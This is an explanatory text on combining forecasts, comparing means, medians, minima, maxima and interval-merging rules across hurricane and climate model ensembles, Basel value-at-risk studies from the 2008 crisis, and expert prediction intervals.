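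One of the four also failed in three of more than 1,200 forecasts, predicting winds above 500 knots, far beyond any real hurricane. The researchers removed those cases because a forecaster would have spotted them at once. In an automatic system, a median would have limited the effect of such a failure.

### Why the mean of many climate models does so well

Climate modellers apply the simple mean to maps of average temperature or rainfall, which they compare with observations at thousands of places at once. In *Performance metrics for climate models* (2008), Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux ranked models separately for many variables, and the order changed considerably from one variable to the next. But the mean of the models outperformed each individual model in nearly every respect.

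The ambiguity decomposition does not guarantee that the mean will beat every member, but a simple example shows how it can. Suppose that at each place the real value and the n models' values all scatter independently around a common centre with variance s². A single model's error is the difference between two such deviations, so its expected square is 2s². The mean of the models has variance s²/n around the centre and the real value still has variance s², so the mean's expected squared error is s²(1 + 1/n). With 20 models that is 1.05s², and the typical error is 28 per cent smaller than a single model's.

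At any one place, some model will probably be closer than the mean by luck. Over thousands of places the luck evens out, so every model's average squared error comes close to 2s², and the mean has a smaller error than any of them. However many models are included, the mean's average squared error never falls below s², because averaging models cannot reproduce reality's own departure from the centre.

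### The models that warmed too much

The calculation assumes that reality and the models scatter around the same centre. Not all the models in CMIP6, the international set of climate simulations prepared for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), met that condition. A model's climate sensitivity is the eventual warming it simulates after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka et al., 2020) reported sensitivities of 1.8 to 5.6°C across 27 models, with ten above 4.5°C. It attributed the rise in sensitivity since the previous generation mainly to the way the models simulate clouds. The IPCC drew on other evidence, including past warming and ancient climates, for its best estimate of 3°C and very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

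With over a third of the models at the high end, both the mean and the median could be too high. Tokarska and colleagues showed in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (2020) that models that had simulated too much warming in recent decades also tended to project more future warming. Using the observed trend to constrain the projections lowered the median projected warming by 2050 under high emissions by more than 16 per cent.

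The IPCC therefore based its temperature projections on a combination of the simulations, observed warming and its own assessment of climate sensitivity. Earlier reports had largely used the raw average. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and colleagues warned other researchers against continuing to average all the models equally. They suggested, among other things, leaving out models whose shorter-term response to carbon dioxide falls outside the IPCC's likely range.

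Averaging cannot remove a bias that the models share, and taking the minimum would offset it only by coincidence. Any rule that uses only the forecasts has this problem, because unbiased models of a hot future and biased models of a mild one could produce the same numbers. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as past warming. That evidence was particularly useful in CMIP6 because the error was concentrated in some of the models, so removing or down-weighting them could help.

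### How often the outcome should fall outside the range

People often treat the lowest and highest members of an ensemble as the limits of what could happen. We can work out how often the outcome should fall outside that range by assuming only that the outcome and the n members are exchangeable. This means that if someone shuffled the n + 1 values and removed the labels, their statistics would not show which one was the outcome.

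Under that assumption, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the outcome exceeds the ensemble's maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). It falls below the minimum with the same probability, so it lies outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1). This result requires that no values tie, but the distribution need not be bell-shaped and the members need not be independent.

| Members | Outcome above the maximum | Outcome outside the range |
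|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The range of even a perfect ensemble of ten members misses the outcome almost one time in five, and a perfect ensemble needs 19 members for its range to be a 90 per cent interval. The maximum of a perfect ensemble of n members is a proper quantile forecast at the level n/(n + 1), unlike the maximum of several point forecasts.

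The table also shows why DeepMind went from 50 possible tracks per storm to 1,000 in 2026. The extra runs hardly improve the average track, since 50 runs already achieve 98 per cent of the variance reduction that averaging can provide, but they are useful for rare events. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) gives the example of rapid intensification, as in Hurricane Melissa. If a scenario has a 1 per cent chance, 50 runs will miss it about three times out of five, whereas 1,000 runs should contain about ten examples.

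### Rank histograms

Meteorologists test exchangeability with a rank histogram. For each past forecast, they sort the members from lowest to highest and note where the outcome falls among them. With ten members, there are eleven possible positions, including below all the members and above them all. If the outcome and the members are exchangeable, each position should be equally common, so about 100 of every 1,100 outcomes should fall in each.

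If the histogram is not flat, its shape indicates what is wrong with the ensemble. Suppose the members and the outcome follow normal curves with the same centre, but the members' standard deviation is half what it should be. About 250 of the 1,100 outcomes would then fall in each end place, giving a U shape, and the outcome would be outside the range 46 per cent of the time instead of 18. If the spread is right but every member runs low by one standard deviation, the histogram slopes, with about 355 outcomes above the maximum and about 14 below the minimum. A hump in the middle means the ensemble is too wide.

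An ensemble with a flat histogram can still be poor. Forecasts that run too high in winter and too low in summer can look much better over a full year than in either season. An uninformative ensemble, such as one drawn at random from past weather, can also produce a flat histogram.

Weather ensembles have often been too narrow. In *A Comparison of the ECMWF, MSC, and NCEP Global Ensemble Prediction Systems* (2005), Buizza and colleagues compared the European, Canadian and American global ensembles over three months of 2002. In all three, the spread of forecasts was too small to consistently include the actual weather. Such ensembles start a model from slightly different conditions, and some also vary its physics, but the runs still share most of the model's faults.

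The 2023 hurricane test contains a far worse case. Before any correction, the four AI models' intensity forecasts had an average error of about 40 knots from the third day on, and their average bias was almost as large, so nearly every forecast must have been too low. The actual wind must therefore have exceeded the highest of the four forecasts in the great majority of cases, compared with 20 per cent for an exchangeable set. The four models' spread in intensity was also less than half that of four conventional models, so a user who took their agreement as a reason for confidence would have been badly misled.

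Ensembles are often too narrow, but not always. Annan and Hargreaves, in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble* (2010), ran the rank test on an earlier generation of climate models and found the ensemble roughly reliable and, if anything, slightly too wide. But they could test it only against the observed climate, which modellers know when they build and adjust their models, so a good result is weaker evidence that the ensemble's range will be reliable for the climate of 2090.

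### Best guesses and possible outcomes

The exchangeability calculation applies to members that each represent one possible outcome, such as a single run of a weather model. Many panels consist of best guesses instead, and their range is narrower still. Ten statisticians asked to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin would all answer 50. Their range would have zero width, and the outcome would fall outside it 92 per cent of the time, even though none of them had made a mistake. A best guess leaves out the chance variation in the outcome, so the range of several best guesses measures only how far the forecasters disagree.

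By the earlier calculation, if ten forecasters' best guesses scatter around the right centre by half as much as the outcome does, the outcome will fall outside their range 46 per cent of the time, even though nobody is biased. The members of the hurricane consensus have this problem too. DeepMind's contribution is the average of many tracks, and averaging removes most of the variation among them. The distance between DeepMind's average and the European model's forecast is therefore a poor guide to how far the storm might stray from both. Users who want a range of outcomes would do better to look at the individual tracks, or to get an interval from each member and combine those (see the section on prediction intervals).

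The National Hurricane Center (NHC) bases its best-known graphic, the forecast cone, on its own past errors. It draws circles around a storm's predicted positions, each large enough to contain two thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years. In the Atlantic, the circles for 2026 have a radius of 39 nautical miles at one day, 95 at three days and 200 at five. Past errors include those the models shared, which the range of the models' forecasts would miss. But the circles are the same size for every storm in a basin, however uncertain its path. The NHC also forecasts the probability of damaging winds at each location, and is developing a version that uses ensembles and AI models to adjust the uncertainty to the storm. Hogsett and Santos give 2028 as the date for its operational use.

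## Bank losses in the 2008 crisis: minimum, maximum, mean and median compared

A bank's supervisors care about only one end of the range of outcomes, the losses so large that they should happen on just one day in a hundred. Many models forecast that loss, and the choice between their minimum, mean, median and maximum directly affects how much capital the bank must hold. The financial crisis of 2008 gave researchers a hard test of all four rules.

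### Value-at-risk and the capital charge

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a forecast of a quantile of a portfolio's loss. If a portfolio's one-day VaR at the 1 per cent level is 2 per cent, the bank should lose more than 2 per cent of the portfolio's value on one day in a hundred. A violation is a day on which the loss exceeds the VaR. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should have 2.5 violations on average.

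Basel II, the 2004 version of the international rules on bank capital, let banks forecast VaR with their own models but penalised them for too many violations. As McAleer, Jiménez-Martín and Pérez-Amaral (2011), in *International Evidence on GFC-robust Forecasts for Risk Management under the Basel Accord*, set out the rule, the daily capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and

(3 + k) × average VaR over the last 60 trading days

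The penalty k depended on the number of violations in the last 250 trading days:

| Violations | Zone | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 |

A bank with an average VaR of 2 per cent had to hold 6 per cent of the portfolio's value if it had three violations, and 7.3 per cent if it had seven. The previous day's VaR mattered only if it was more than three times the recent average. The supervisor could also impose a stricter outside model if there were too many violations. If violations are independent, a correct model has about an 11 per cent chance of leaving the green zone in a given year and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the red zone.

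The studies below use one-day losses. The actual charge used ten-day losses, according to GlobalCapital's *MARKET RISK CAPITAL*, but the models rank the same if a bank gets the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by a constant.

These studies also write VaR as a negative return, so the minimum is the most cautious forecast and the maximum is the least cautious. If five models forecast −2.0, −2.3, −2.5, −2.9 and −4.0 per cent, the minimum (which the papers call the infimum) is −4.0 and the maximum (the supremum) is −2.0.

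### How often each rule should have a violation

Suppose n models each have a true violation rate of exactly 1 per cent. A loss exceeds the most cautious forecast (the minimum) only if it exceeds all the others too, so the minimum's violation rate is at most 1 per cent. A loss exceeds the least cautious forecast (the maximum) whenever it exceeds at least one forecast, so the maximum's rate is at least 1 per cent and at most n per cent, the sum of the models' rates.

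With ten models, the maximum could have as few as 2.5 violations a year, the correct rate, if all ten always give the same forecast, or as many as 25, on 10 per cent of days, if no two ever have a violation on the same day. The minimum would also have 2.5 in the first case, but none in the second. Models that are right on average can still bring the maximum close to 25, because each may be too lax in some weeks and too strict in others, and the maximum takes the most lax forecast each day.

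The median has a much tighter limit. With ten models, a loss can exceed the median only if it exceeds at least five of the forecasts. The models have an average of 0.1 violations a day between them, so days with five or more violations cannot make up more than 0.1/5, or 2 per cent, of all days. The mean has no limit this tight, because a single extremely lax forecast can make the mean too lax.

These limits hold only if the individual models are correct. In a crisis, all the models may underestimate risk at once, and then even the minimum can have too many violations.

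### Nine stock indices

The same three authors first proposed the median in *GFC-Robust Risk Management Strategies under the Basel Accord* (2010; GFC stands for global financial crisis), where they tested it on the American S&P 500 index. Their 2011 study extended the test to nine indices in Europe, the United States and Asia. For most indices, the crisis period ran from August 2008 to March 2009. The pre-crisis period began in January 2008, and the post-crisis period ended in October 2010.

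Each of the ten models forecasts tomorrow's volatility, the standard deviation of the return, and multiplies it by a factor to get the VaR. For a normal curve the factor is 2.33. The simplest model, RiskMetrics, weights the previous variance forecast by 94 per cent and the latest squared return by 6 per cent. If the forecast volatility is 1 per cent and the market falls by 5 per cent, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44. The volatility forecast rises to 1.56 per cent and the VaR from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent. But the VaR rises only after the 5 per cent fall, which was already a violation because it exceeded the VaR of 2.3 per cent.

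The other nine models combine three ways of updating the variance (GARCH, GJR and EGARCH) with three error distributions (normal, generalised normal and Student's t). GJR and EGARCH can react more strongly to falls than to rises. Student's t allows for more extreme days, so it usually gives a more cautious VaR. All these models estimate turbulence from recent returns, so they all tend to react late when it starts.

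McAleer and colleagues report the violations for every index, scaled to 250 days. The first three columns below average those figures over eight indices. The averages exclude Hong Kong's Hang Seng because its pre-crisis figures are 1.7 violations for the least cautious forecast and 5.0 for the most cautious, which cannot be right.

| Rule | Before | During | After | Indices with more than 8 violations during the crisis |
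|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (most cautious) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0 of 9 |
| Mean | 3.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1 of 9 |
| Median | 3.1 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 1 of 9 |
| Maximum (least cautious) | 7.6 | 14.3 | 8.2 | 8 of 9 |

The authors treated eight violations as the most a bank could risk without coming too close to the red zone. Before the crisis, the maximum had the lowest capital charge for seven indices and stayed within that limit for six of them. During the crisis, it exceeded the limit for seven indices according to the paper's text, but eight according to its table. For the German DAX and the Dow Jones, penalties raised its charge above those of four of the other 13 forecasts.

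The minimum had almost exactly the right number of violations during the crisis, but only because two errors happened to offset each other. The models' forecasts were not cautious enough, and taking the lowest of ten forecasts biases the result towards caution. When markets calmed down, the second error remained, and violations fell to less than half the correct number. The minimum was also the most expensive of all 14 forecasts for every index in every period.

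During the crisis, the median stayed under eight violations for all nine indices except London's FTSE 100, where it had 11.4. Afterwards, it stayed under eight for all nine. McAleer and colleagues conclude that the median is a prudent and profitable rule in both calm and turbulent times. However, their discussion compares it with the maximum, EGARCH and RiskMetrics, not with the mean, which did about as well in their tables. During the crisis, the mean also stayed under eight violations for every index except the FTSE 100, where it had 9.5.

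The mean and the median differed mainly in their charges. The median's charge was lower in 24 of the 27 combinations of index and period, probably because the most cautious models pulled the mean towards larger losses. The paper gives only the ranking of the charges, so the difference may have been tiny. On pinball loss, the mean did better in 15 of the 27 cases and the median in 12. Ten models of such similar design rarely produce a wild forecast, so the median's robustness to outliers was of little use. Both rules had more than twice the correct number of violations during the crisis, because most of the models reacted too late.

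### The S&P 500 with extreme-value models

From January 2000 to August 2008, the S&P 500 fell by 4 per cent or more on only four days. It did so on 17 days in the following six months. *GFC-Robust Risk Management Under the Basel Accord Using Extreme Value Methodologies* (Araújo Santos, Jiménez-Martín and colleagues, 2011) therefore added three models designed for rare events. One adjusts past returns for volatility, then estimates the size of extreme losses from only the most extreme tenth. The other two, versions of a model called DPOT, also use the time since recent large losses.

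Unlike the nine-index study, this one gives the charges themselves, as a percentage of the portfolio's value. The table shows the three combinations reported and the model with the lowest charge in each period. Any forecast that put the bank in the red zone at any time was ruled out first, which excludes the maximum.

| Forecast | Before | During | After | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (most cautious) | 11.84 | 27.32 | 14.37 | 16.20 |
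| Median | 9.38 | 24.15 | 11.00 | 13.03 |
| Maximum (least cautious) | 7.95 | 18.50 | 11.11 | 11.84 |
| GARCH, generalised normal (cheapest before) | 9.32 | 25.72 | 11.31 | 13.50 |
| DPOT, second version (cheapest during) | 9.71 | 19.73 | 12.71 | 13.40 |
| GJR, generalised normal (cheapest after) | 9.33 | 25.16 | 10.47 | 12.87 |

The GJR model had the lowest average charge of any single model over the whole period, 12.87 per cent against 13.03 for the median, but nobody could have been confident of picking it in advance. Just before the crisis, its charge was 0.01 percentage points higher than the GARCH model's. A bank that chose GARCH for that reason would have had a charge of 25.72 per cent during the crisis, against 24.15 for the median. If it had then switched to DPOT, the best model during the crisis, its charge afterwards would have been 12.71 per cent, against 11.00 for the median.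 Choosing the most recent best model would therefore have led to a higher charge than the median both times. A bank that knew in advance which model would be best in each period would have had an average charge of about 11.9 per cent.

During the crisis, the minimum required 13 per cent more capital than the median but had violations on the same share of days, 1.4 per cent. The maximum had violations on 8.3 per cent of days and spent 82 per cent of the crisis in the red zone. After the crisis it was in the red zone 89 per cent of the time, and penalties raised its capital requirement slightly above the median's, even though its VaR was never the more cautious of the two.

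Jimenez-Martin, McAleer and colleagues (2013) argue in *GFC-robust risk management under the Basel Accord using extreme value methodologies*, the published version of this study, that the median should be even more robust than the mean when a crisis produces more extreme values. This is true when individual forecasts are extreme, but less relevant when the extreme values are the market's own falls, which affect every model. The nine-index tables show no such advantage for the median.

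### A penalty that barely punishes

A poor forecast can produce a low capital charge. *It Pays to Violate* (da Veiga, Chan and McAleer, 2009) tested five volatility models under several error distributions and found that the lowest charges came from models with too many violations. It concluded that the Basel penalties were too mild and proposed a different scale.

This may be because the penalty only offsets the reduction in the capital charge from reporting a low VaR. Suppose returns follow a normal curve and a bank's VaR is so low that it has violations on 2 per cent of days, or five a year. The 2 per cent quantile lies 2.05 standard deviations below the mean and the 1 per cent quantile 2.33, so the bank is reporting 88 per cent of the correct VaR. Its multiplier rises from 3 to 3.4, and 3.4 × 0.88 is 3.0, so its charge is the same as if it had reported the correct VaR. The same is true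 at ten violations, where the bank reports 75 per cent of the correct VaR and the multiplier is 4.

A bank with four violations incurs no penalty, and its capital charge is about 8 per cent lower than an honest bank's. Beyond ten violations, the multiplier stops rising. A bank with 15 violations would report 67 per cent of the correct VaR and have a capital charge 11 per cent lower than an honest bank's, unless the supervisor stepped in. The penalty also comes late, because violations have to build up first. Ranking forecasts by capital charge therefore tends to favour those that understate risk, and the limit of eight violations in the nine-index study only partly corrects this.

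Real banks did not always act on the incentive. McAleer and colleagues cite studies which found that some institutions overstated their risk to regulators, perhaps to avoid intervention. Such a bank's forecasts would be closer to the minimum than to the maximum, and it would have to hold extra capital every day.

Their other measures are also more biased towards the median than they first appear. One is accumulated losses, the total amount by which losses exceeded the VaR. For each period, they compare the median with the maximum, EGARCH and RiskMetrics on nine indices, making 27 comparisons. The median did better in 23, 26 and 23 of them in the three periods. But the maximum is never more cautious than the median, so its accumulated losses can never be smaller. The nine comparisons with the maximum in each period therefore could not have gone against the median.

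The nine indices also provide much less evidence than nine independent tests would, because they all went through the same crisis and their returns moved closely together. The correlation was 0.97 between the Dow Jones and the S&P 500, and 0.89 between the Paris and London indices. Each index's crisis period was chosen afterwards, from its peak to its trough, so it was certain to contain many large falls and to be followed by a recovery. For most indices that period lasted only about seven months, so one violation adds about 1.7 to the annual rate. On the Dow Jones, the difference between the median's 3.3 violations a year and the mean's 5.0 is a single day.

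Araújo Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not show the median to be the best rule for minimising charges or penalties. The results are good evidence against using the maximum, which failed almost everywhere, and against using the minimum in calm periods, but they are weak evidence for choosing the median over the mean.

### When one kind of error costs more than the other

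A user who would lose far more from an underestimate than from an overestimate, or the reverse, needs a quantile forecast rather than the minimum or maximum of the models' forecasts. The relative size of the two losses determines which quantile.

Suppose a shop orders bread each morning. Every missed sale costs it 4 euros in profit and goodwill, and every unsold loaf costs 1 euro. If p is the probability that demand will be no higher than the number already ordered, one more loaf saves 4 euros with probability 1 − p and wastes 1 euro with probability p. Ordering more is worthwhile as long as 4(1 − p) is greater than p, which means until p reaches 0.8. In general, the best order is the quantile at the level

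cost of a shortage / (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

This is the same calculation as minimising the pinball loss, with the two costs as its weights.

Five models forecast average demand of 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104 loaves. The mean forecast is 100, and past errors of the mean forecast follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20 loaves. Adding those errors to the mean gives a predictive distribution, which is the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its 80 per cent quantile is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 loaves.

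| Order | Loaves | Chance that demand is no higher | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the forecasts | 100 | 50% | €39.9 |
| Maximum of the forecasts | 104 | 58% | €34.7 |
| 80 per cent quantile | 117 | 80% | €28.0 |

Ordering the maximum rather than the mean correctly raises the order, but achieves less than half of the possible saving. As with any set of best guesses, the size of the increase depends only on how far the models disagree. If the five models had forecast 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, and the mean's past errors had been just as large, ordering the maximum would have had an expected cost of €40.8. This is worse than ordering the mean, although neither the costs nor the uncertainty had changed.

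VaR forecasts already treat underestimating losses as worse than overestimating them. At the 1 per cent level, the pinball loss weighs each euro of loss beyond the VaR 99 times as heavily as each euro by which the VaR proves too cautious. Each model's forecast is therefore already far into the tail before anyone combines them. Taking the most cautious of ten such forecasts adds a second safety margin of unknown size. A bank that wants more protection than a 1 per cent VaR provides could average the models' 0.5 per cent VaRs instead.

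### Expected shortfall and the current Basel rules

VaR does not measure how bad the violations are. Suppose the five worst losses in 200 days are 3, 3.5, 4, 5 and 9 per cent. If the worst had been 20 instead of 9, the VaR at the 2.5 per cent level would be the same. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the VaR, would rise from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent.

VaR can also make diversification look dangerous. For example, if two independent loans each have a 2 per cent chance of losing €100, each has a VaR of zero at the 2.5 per cent level. The chance that at least one defaults is nearly 4 per cent, so the VaR of the two together is €100. Their expected shortfalls are €80 each but only about €102 together, which is less than the €160 sum and correctly shows that diversification reduces risk.

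Basel III, the successor to Basel II, shifted the emphasis to expected shortfall, typically at the 2.5 per cent level. VaR is still in use, and *Combining Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall forecasts via the Model Confidence Set* (Amendola, Candila and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as the main risk measures under the current rules. The crisis studies use Basel II charges, so they test the four combination rules under past regulations and don't show what a bank would pay today.

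Expected shortfall is harder to score than VaR because no penalty applied to it alone is lowest on average for the correct forecast. In 2016 Fissler and Ziegel published a family of penalties that work for VaR and expected shortfall together, and researchers have since used these penalties to compare models and to fit weights.

### Combining ninety methods

The largest test of such combinations is *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, which used 90 methods on six stock indices. The test period was the final 1,800 trading days, which ended in May 2022 and included the pandemic. The methods ranged from historical simulation, which estimates VaR directly from recent returns, to models that use prices recorded every five minutes.

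Besides the mean, the median and several trimmed means, the authors tried:

- The mode, which is the peak of a smooth curve drawn through the 90 forecasts.
- Probability averaging. This turns each method's VaR and expected shortfall into a full distribution, averages the distributions' probabilities and reads the combined forecasts off the result. It gives more cautious forecasts than averaging the VaRs themselves (the section on prediction intervals explains why).
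- Weights that shrink exponentially as a method's past penalty grows, much like the trained weights in the COVID-19 hub, with one parameter to fit.
- Separately fitted weights for VaR and for the gap between VaR and expected shortfall. With 90 methods, this means estimating 178 weights.
- The same fitted weights with a penalty that pulls them towards equality.

The table shows the average percentage by which each approach improved on historical simulation over 250 days. The best member chosen beforehand is the method with the lowest penalty over the preceding 1,800 or 900 days.

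| Approach | 90 methods, 1,800 days | 6 methods, 1,800 days | 90 methods, 900 days | 6 methods, 900 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best member chosen beforehand | 13.5 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| Simple mean | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Median | 14.2 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Mode | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Trimmed mean, both ends | 14.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Trimmed mean, least cautious dropped | 14.3 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
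| Trimmed mean, most cautious dropped | 13.8 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Probability averaging | 14.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| Weights from past penalties | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Separately fitted weights | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| Fitted weights pulled towards equality | 14.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 17.1 |

Dropping the least cautious forecasts before averaging moves the mean part of the way towards the minimum. The number to drop was chosen each day from past results. With 90 methods and the longer window, this trimmed mean did better than the simple mean, while dropping the most cautious forecasts did worse, so the pool tended to underestimate risk. A user with a record of past results can correct a shared bias by about the right amount, which the minimum would do only by luck.

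In the longer window, every combination of the 90 methods did at least as well as the best member chosen beforehand. With six methods chosen for diversity and accuracy, the simple mean and the median did worse than that member in both windows. Two of the six were crude benchmarks, which made up a third of the simple mean, while only nine of the 90 methods were of this kind. Weights based on past accuracy, which could reduce the influence of the two benchmarks, gave the best results in the small pool.

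The 178 fitted weights did well even though 1,800 days contain only about 45 violations at the 2.5 per cent level. This was because the weights all had to be positive and sum to one, a restriction that also helped in forecasts of growth and inflation. Pulling the weights towards equality slightly reduced the average improvement, though it gave a better average rank with 90 methods and the longer window.

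Most of these differences are small. A test for identifying which approaches might be the best kept the simple mean for five or six of the six indices, depending on the penalty. The approaches differed a little more clearly in calibration. Only probability averaging and two versions of the fitted weights passed all four calibration tests for every index. For two indices, the simple mean failed one of these tests, which also checks whether violations come in clusters.

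Amendola and colleagues found a bigger disadvantage for the plain mean and median in a pool with many poor models. They used 32 models on nine indices and tested the forecasts from about the end of 2018 to June 2022. For the S&P 500 at the 2.5 per cent level, only seven of the 32 models passed all six calibration tests. The mean of all 32 also passed, but with most of the models faulty, the median had the wrong number of violations.

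Amendola and colleagues' own method removes weak models before combining the rest. Each day, a statistical test drops the models whose recent penalties were clearly worse than the others', and the method weights the remaining models by past accuracy. They then counted the indices for which each forecast passed every calibration test and remained among the models that might be the best. At the 2.5 per cent level, their most successful version met both conditions for seven of the nine indices, the best single models for five, and the mean and the median for three each. At the 1 per cent level, the counts were six, five, three and three.

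## Prediction intervals: the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound

A prediction interval has two bounds, unlike a value-at-risk forecast, which is a single quantile. The most cautious combination is therefore an envelope that runs from the lowest lower bound that any member gives to the highest upper bound. The envelope contains every member's interval, so its coverage is at least as high as any member's. This is useful if the members' intervals are too narrow, as they often are, but the envelope can easily become far too wide.

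### Rules for merging intervals

Most rules treat the lower bounds and the upper bounds as two separate lists:

- Mean bounds and median bounds take the mean or the median of each list.
- Symmetric trimming takes the trimmed mean of each list.
- Exterior trimming drops the lowest lower bounds and the highest upper bounds before averaging, which narrows the interval.
- Interior trimming drops the highest lower bounds and the lowest upper bounds, which widens it. Dropping all but one forecast from each list gives the envelope.
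- Quartile bounds take the lower quartile of the lower bounds and the upper quartile of the upper bounds.
- Probability averaging, as in the study of 90 methods for bank losses, reads both bounds off an average of the members' full distributions.

The usual penalty is the interval score, one of the parts of the COVID-19 hub's weighted interval score. If α is the probability that the outcome should fall outside the interval, then

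interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Suppose five models give 80 per cent intervals for next month's sales: 80 to 100, 90 to 110, 94 to 108, 98 to 118 and 105 to 135. Since α is 0.2, each unit outside the interval is penalised as much as ten units of width. In the table, trimming drops one forecast from an end, and probability averaging assumes normal distributions.

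| Rule | Combined interval | Score if sales are 104 | Score if sales are 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior trimming | 96.8 to 109.0 | 12.3 | 122.3 |
| Median bounds | 94.0 to 110.0 | 16.0 | 116.0 |
| Symmetric trimming | 94.0 to 112.0 | 18.0 | 98.0 |
| Mean bounds | 93.4 to 114.2 | 20.8 | 78.8 |
| Interior trimming | 90.5 to 117.8 | 27.3 | 49.8 |
| Quartile bounds | 90.0 to 118.0 | 28.0 | 48.0 |
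| Probability averaging | 88.3 to 121.4 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Envelope | 80.0 to 135.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

All eight intervals contain 104, so the narrowest scores best if sales are 104. If sales are 120, the narrow intervals score badly, but the envelope still scores worse than three other rules because it is so wide.

An interval that is too wide can score as badly as one that is too narrow. If outcomes follow a normal curve, a 90 per cent interval that is half the correct width contains 59 per cent of outcomes, and its average score is about 52 per cent worse than the correct interval's. An interval that is twice the correct width contains 99.9 per cent of outcomes, and its average score is about 60 per cent worse.

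### How quickly the envelope's coverage grows

Suppose each of n members has a probability a of missing on each side, so that its coverage is 1 − 2a. The outcome falls below the envelope only if it is below every member's lower bound. If the members' misses are independent, this has probability aⁿ. The same is true above the envelope, so

coverage of the envelope = 1 − 2aⁿ

For 50 per cent intervals, a is 0.25. Two members give a coverage of 87.5 per cent, and four give 99.2 per cent. For 90 per cent intervals, a is 0.05, and just two members give 99.5 per cent.

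If two independent 50 per cent intervals are each equally likely to be too high or too low, their envelope contains the outcome 87.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the intervals contains the outcome in 75 per cent of cases. In another 12.5 per cent, one interval is too high, the other is too low, and the outcome falls in the gap between them, which the envelope covers.

The misses are rarely independent, because the models all forecast the same outcome. An unpredictable jump in sales would make every model's forecast too low. If half of each model's error variance comes from such jumps and the rest is independent, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5. The next table shows the envelope's coverage when the models' errors are jointly normal and their intervals are equally wide.

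| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 50% intervals | 87.5% | 76% | 61% |
| Four 50% intervals | 99.2% | 90% | 70% |
| Two 90% intervals | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.6% |
| Four 90% intervals | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.7% |

If all the members gave the same interval, the envelope would have the same coverage as each of them. Correlation among the members therefore limits the overshoot, but it also limits how much the envelope can correct for overconfident members, whose intervals are too narrow.

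### Intervals from analysts, traders and students

People's intervals are usually much too narrow. *Combining Interval Forecasts* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2017) compares several simple rules for combining them, using forecasts from professionals. In one experiment, 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90 per cent intervals for five quantities one, two and three months ahead. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) describes the results for groups of up to 20 analysts. The coverage of the envelope, which runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, rose quickly with group size and was close to 100 per cent at 20. Intervals built from the mean or median bounds improved much less and remained overconfident even in the largest groups. Averaging probabilities reduced the overconfidence considerably, though coverage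 rose more slowly than with the envelope.

The envelope's midpoint was also less accurate. Its average distance from the outcome increased as groups grew, whereas that distance fell for the other rules. One very low lower bound or very high upper bound is enough to pull the midpoint away from the group's best guess.

Park and Budescu reanalysed three more sets of intervals. In the first, 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students gave 90 per cent intervals for 20 quantities, such as the length of the Orinoco and the number of pharmacies in Germany. Their intervals contained the true value for only 33 per cent of the general-knowledge questions and 22 per cent of those on economics and finance. To measure the effect of group size, Park and Budescu repeatedly drew 64 people at random, split them into equal groups and merged the intervals within each group.

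The envelope's coverage rose to 100 per cent in both domains, so extreme overconfidence became underconfidence. Mean and median bounds never came close to 90 per cent coverage, and coverage with mean bounds sometimes fell as groups got larger. Quartile bounds had much higher coverage than either, but improved little beyond groups of four. Symmetric trimming did better than mean bounds. It also did better than exterior trimming, presumably because exterior trimming narrows intervals that are already too narrow.

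The second set came from 25 students who gave 80 per cent intervals for 48 quantities, such as car prices and the box-office takings of films. Quartile bounds achieved 81.5 per cent coverage with groups of eight and 83 per cent with groups of 16, close to the 80 per cent target. Mean bounds, median bounds and probability averaging never exceeded 65 per cent, while the envelope overshot the target in large groups.

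The results changed when the forecasters were only slightly overconfident. In the third set, 63 business students forecast the prices of 40 anonymous stocks from a year of monthly prices, and their 90 per cent intervals contained the actual price 82 per cent of the time. Mean and especially median bounds worked best. With groups of four or more, quartile bounds and probability averaging had coverage above 90 per cent, and the envelope's coverage reached 99.4 per cent with eight people.

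The results for probability averaging need some caution, because the formula Park and Budescu print for it leaves out the disagreement between the members' midpoints. This disagreement is the main reason probability averaging normally gives wider intervals than averaging the bounds.

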